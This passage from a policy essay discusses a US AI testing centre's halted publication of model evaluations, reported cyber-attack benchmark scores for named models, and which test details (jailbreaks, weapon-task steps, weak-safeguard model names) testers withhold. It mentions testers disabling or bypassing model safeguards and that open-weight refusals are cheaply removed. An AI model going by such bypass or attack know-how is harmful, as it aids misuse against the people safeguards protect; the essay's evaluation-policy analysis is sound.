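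On 13 August the Democrat Khanna (2026) asked the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, why the centre had been unable to publish its reports, and requested an answer by 1 September. He was especially concerned about Chinese propaganda. Under the administration's own AI Action Plan, the centre was to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and publish the results "as appropriate", but according to press reports the centre had dropped this subject from its latest evaluations.

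By then the centre had published two more assessments, one of GLM-5.2 on 17 July and one of Kimi K3, jointly with AISI, on 23 July. The GLM-5.2 report has chapters on general ability, hacking, attacks on agents and safeguards, but none on propaganda or censorship, which fits Khanna's complaint. The White House may have allowed these reports because they concerned Chinese models, or the officials may have relaxed the halt for a time. ABC News reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That seems broadly right for the autumn, apart from general advice such as the October guidance on test environments.

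Because both July assessments were about Chinese models, readers learned about American ones only through the comparisons. The GLM-5.2 report includes these scores:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench (building attacks on Chrome's code) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
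| PortBench (non-public programming test) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |

This is useful information about three American models, although it appears in a report with a Chinese model in the title. CAISI switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would get less from them. The text of the Kimi K3 assessment is less informative because it compares Kimi K3 with "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" without naming them.

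The public could not see the government's rules for testing. In a letter published in August (Office of Senator Warner, 2026), senators called for a clear public framework in place of "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" on American models. The White House had still not released its voluntary testing framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

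### A new line to the White House

In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites the news site The Information, adds that about six months earlier Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. The informal reporting line that ABC News described in November may be a looser version of this plan.

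The critics' fear that the White House will bury unwelcome findings is more serious because Cairncross, one of the two proposed supervisors, helped to order the halt in June. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a matter of national security, which favours secrecy and overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. A security agency has much less reason to find out whether a model treats job applicants fairly than whether it can attack a power station.

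Those who welcome the move, because it could bring the centre prominence and money, may also be right. They and the critics have different audiences in mind. Leaders closer to decision-makers can get results to them in time, but everyone else may end up worse informed. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring the centre to publish a summary of each assessment within, say, 90 days, unless a named official gave Congress a written reason for the delay. The centre's existing mandate does not require this. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page in late November, the centre still had the job of leading "unclassified evaluations", but a government can leave an unclassified report unpublished.

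### What testers can safely publish

Some secrecy protects people, and some protects the test itself. Testers can usually withhold the dangerous detail and still publish the finding.

| Detail | Reason to withhold it | What to publish instead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steps of a biological or chemical task | They could help somebody make a weapon | The skill tested, and the model's score compared with experts' |
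| Questions in a private test | Developers could train models on them | A description of the test, the number of tasks and the scores |
| A working jailbreak | Attackers could copy it | The kind of misuse it allowed and how long an expert took to find it |
| The name of a model with weak safeguards | Attackers would know which model to use | The name, once the developer has had time to fix the fault |

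AISI's *Trends Report* already follows the approach in the first and third rows. It withholds the details of its high-risk tasks but publishes how models compare with people with doctorates. CAISI similarly describes PortBench without releasing it. Naming a model after a delay would go further than the *Trends Report* did, but researchers often handle software flaws this way, reporting them privately before they publish.

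Waiting for a fix before disclosing weak safeguards works badly for open-weight models, because developers cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded, so the wait could last forever. Keeping the model's name secret also protects very little, since anyone with some skill can cheaply remove its trained refusals. Testers might as well say at once that its safeguards are weak and withhold only the most dangerous methods.

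Publishing a score can carry some risk, since criminals could use it to find the model that is best at hacking. This is a reason for care with an unreleased model, but a weaker one once the model is on sale and its developer and several commercial firms have published their own rankings. A government that builds a classified test could keep the questions secret and publish the score, along with enough about the method for readers to understand what the score means.

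Too much secrecy also makes errors harder to find. In its July report, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points. Six days later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave the same model 24 per cent on the same test, without explaining the change. The difference is small and probably comes from new runs or a different set-up, but outside specialists can notice it and ask about it only because both reports are public.

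Readers should also be able to tell when a tester has left something out. SecureBio, as described earlier, tells readers whether an omission affects its conclusions. Government institutes could easily do the same with a short statement such as "We withheld the tasks, and this does not change the result." Officials would find it awkward to sign that if it were false.

### Whether published findings change what people believe

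The Kimi K3 assessment shows what can happen to a finding after publication. The joint page, from July 2026, reported that Kimi K3 did much worse than the leading American models, reaching step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, while they reached 28.5. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

Three weeks later Khanna quoted the sentence about safeguards in his letter to Lutnick, which is clear evidence that a published test can reach a legislator and shape his questions. But he left out the finding the testers had put first, that Kimi K3 was well behind American models. The Decoder gave a fuller account. It reported that gap, the warning that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems, and the lack of active defenders in the simulated network. The difference is not surprising, since Khanna was making a political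 case and The Decoder was reporting news, but it means that what citizens learn depends heavily on who passes the finding on.

AISI's research offers some indirect evidence about beliefs. In an experiment for the *Trends Report*, people researched political issues with either a chatbot or an internet search. Both methods made them more likely to believe accurate information and less likely to believe misinformation, and the two methods had almost identical effects. So people can learn from reliable information when they look for it. AISI cautions that other studies have found chatbots do more to spread misinformation.

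The participants had been asked to look something up, but most citizens will never open a published report on AI tests. AISI's survey of nearly 2,500 British voters found that about 13 per cent of eligible voters used a chatbot to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. This gives only a rough idea of how few people seek out such information. Many more presumably used other sources, but an election also gets far more attention than a technical report.

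Changing people's minds is also different from informing them. In another AISI study, people talked to chatbots about political issues, and researchers measured how much their attitudes changed. Larger models were more persuasive, and so were models told to fill the conversation with facts, but that instruction also made the models' claims less accurate. If a government judged a report only by whether it changed attitudes to AI, it might reward the version with the most striking claims.

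These experiments concern politics, so they do not show what people learn from model test results. AISI could find out by randomly assigning a few thousand people to read a page from the *Trends Report*, the same page with the models named, or something unrelated. A month later, they would all answer a few factual questions and say how sure they were. The questions could include whether AISI had got past the safeguards of every system it tested (it had) and whether it had seen models copying themselves without instructions (it had not).

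If readers got the first answer right and the second wrong, the page would have frightened them more than it informed them. If naming the models made no difference, AISI would have less reason to risk upsetting developers for the sake of citizens, although specialists would still want the names. AISI has experience of such studies, having surveyed more than 2,000 people about their use of chatbots for emotional support. A third had used them that way in the past year, so many of the people it would ask already have a personal stake in how these models behave.
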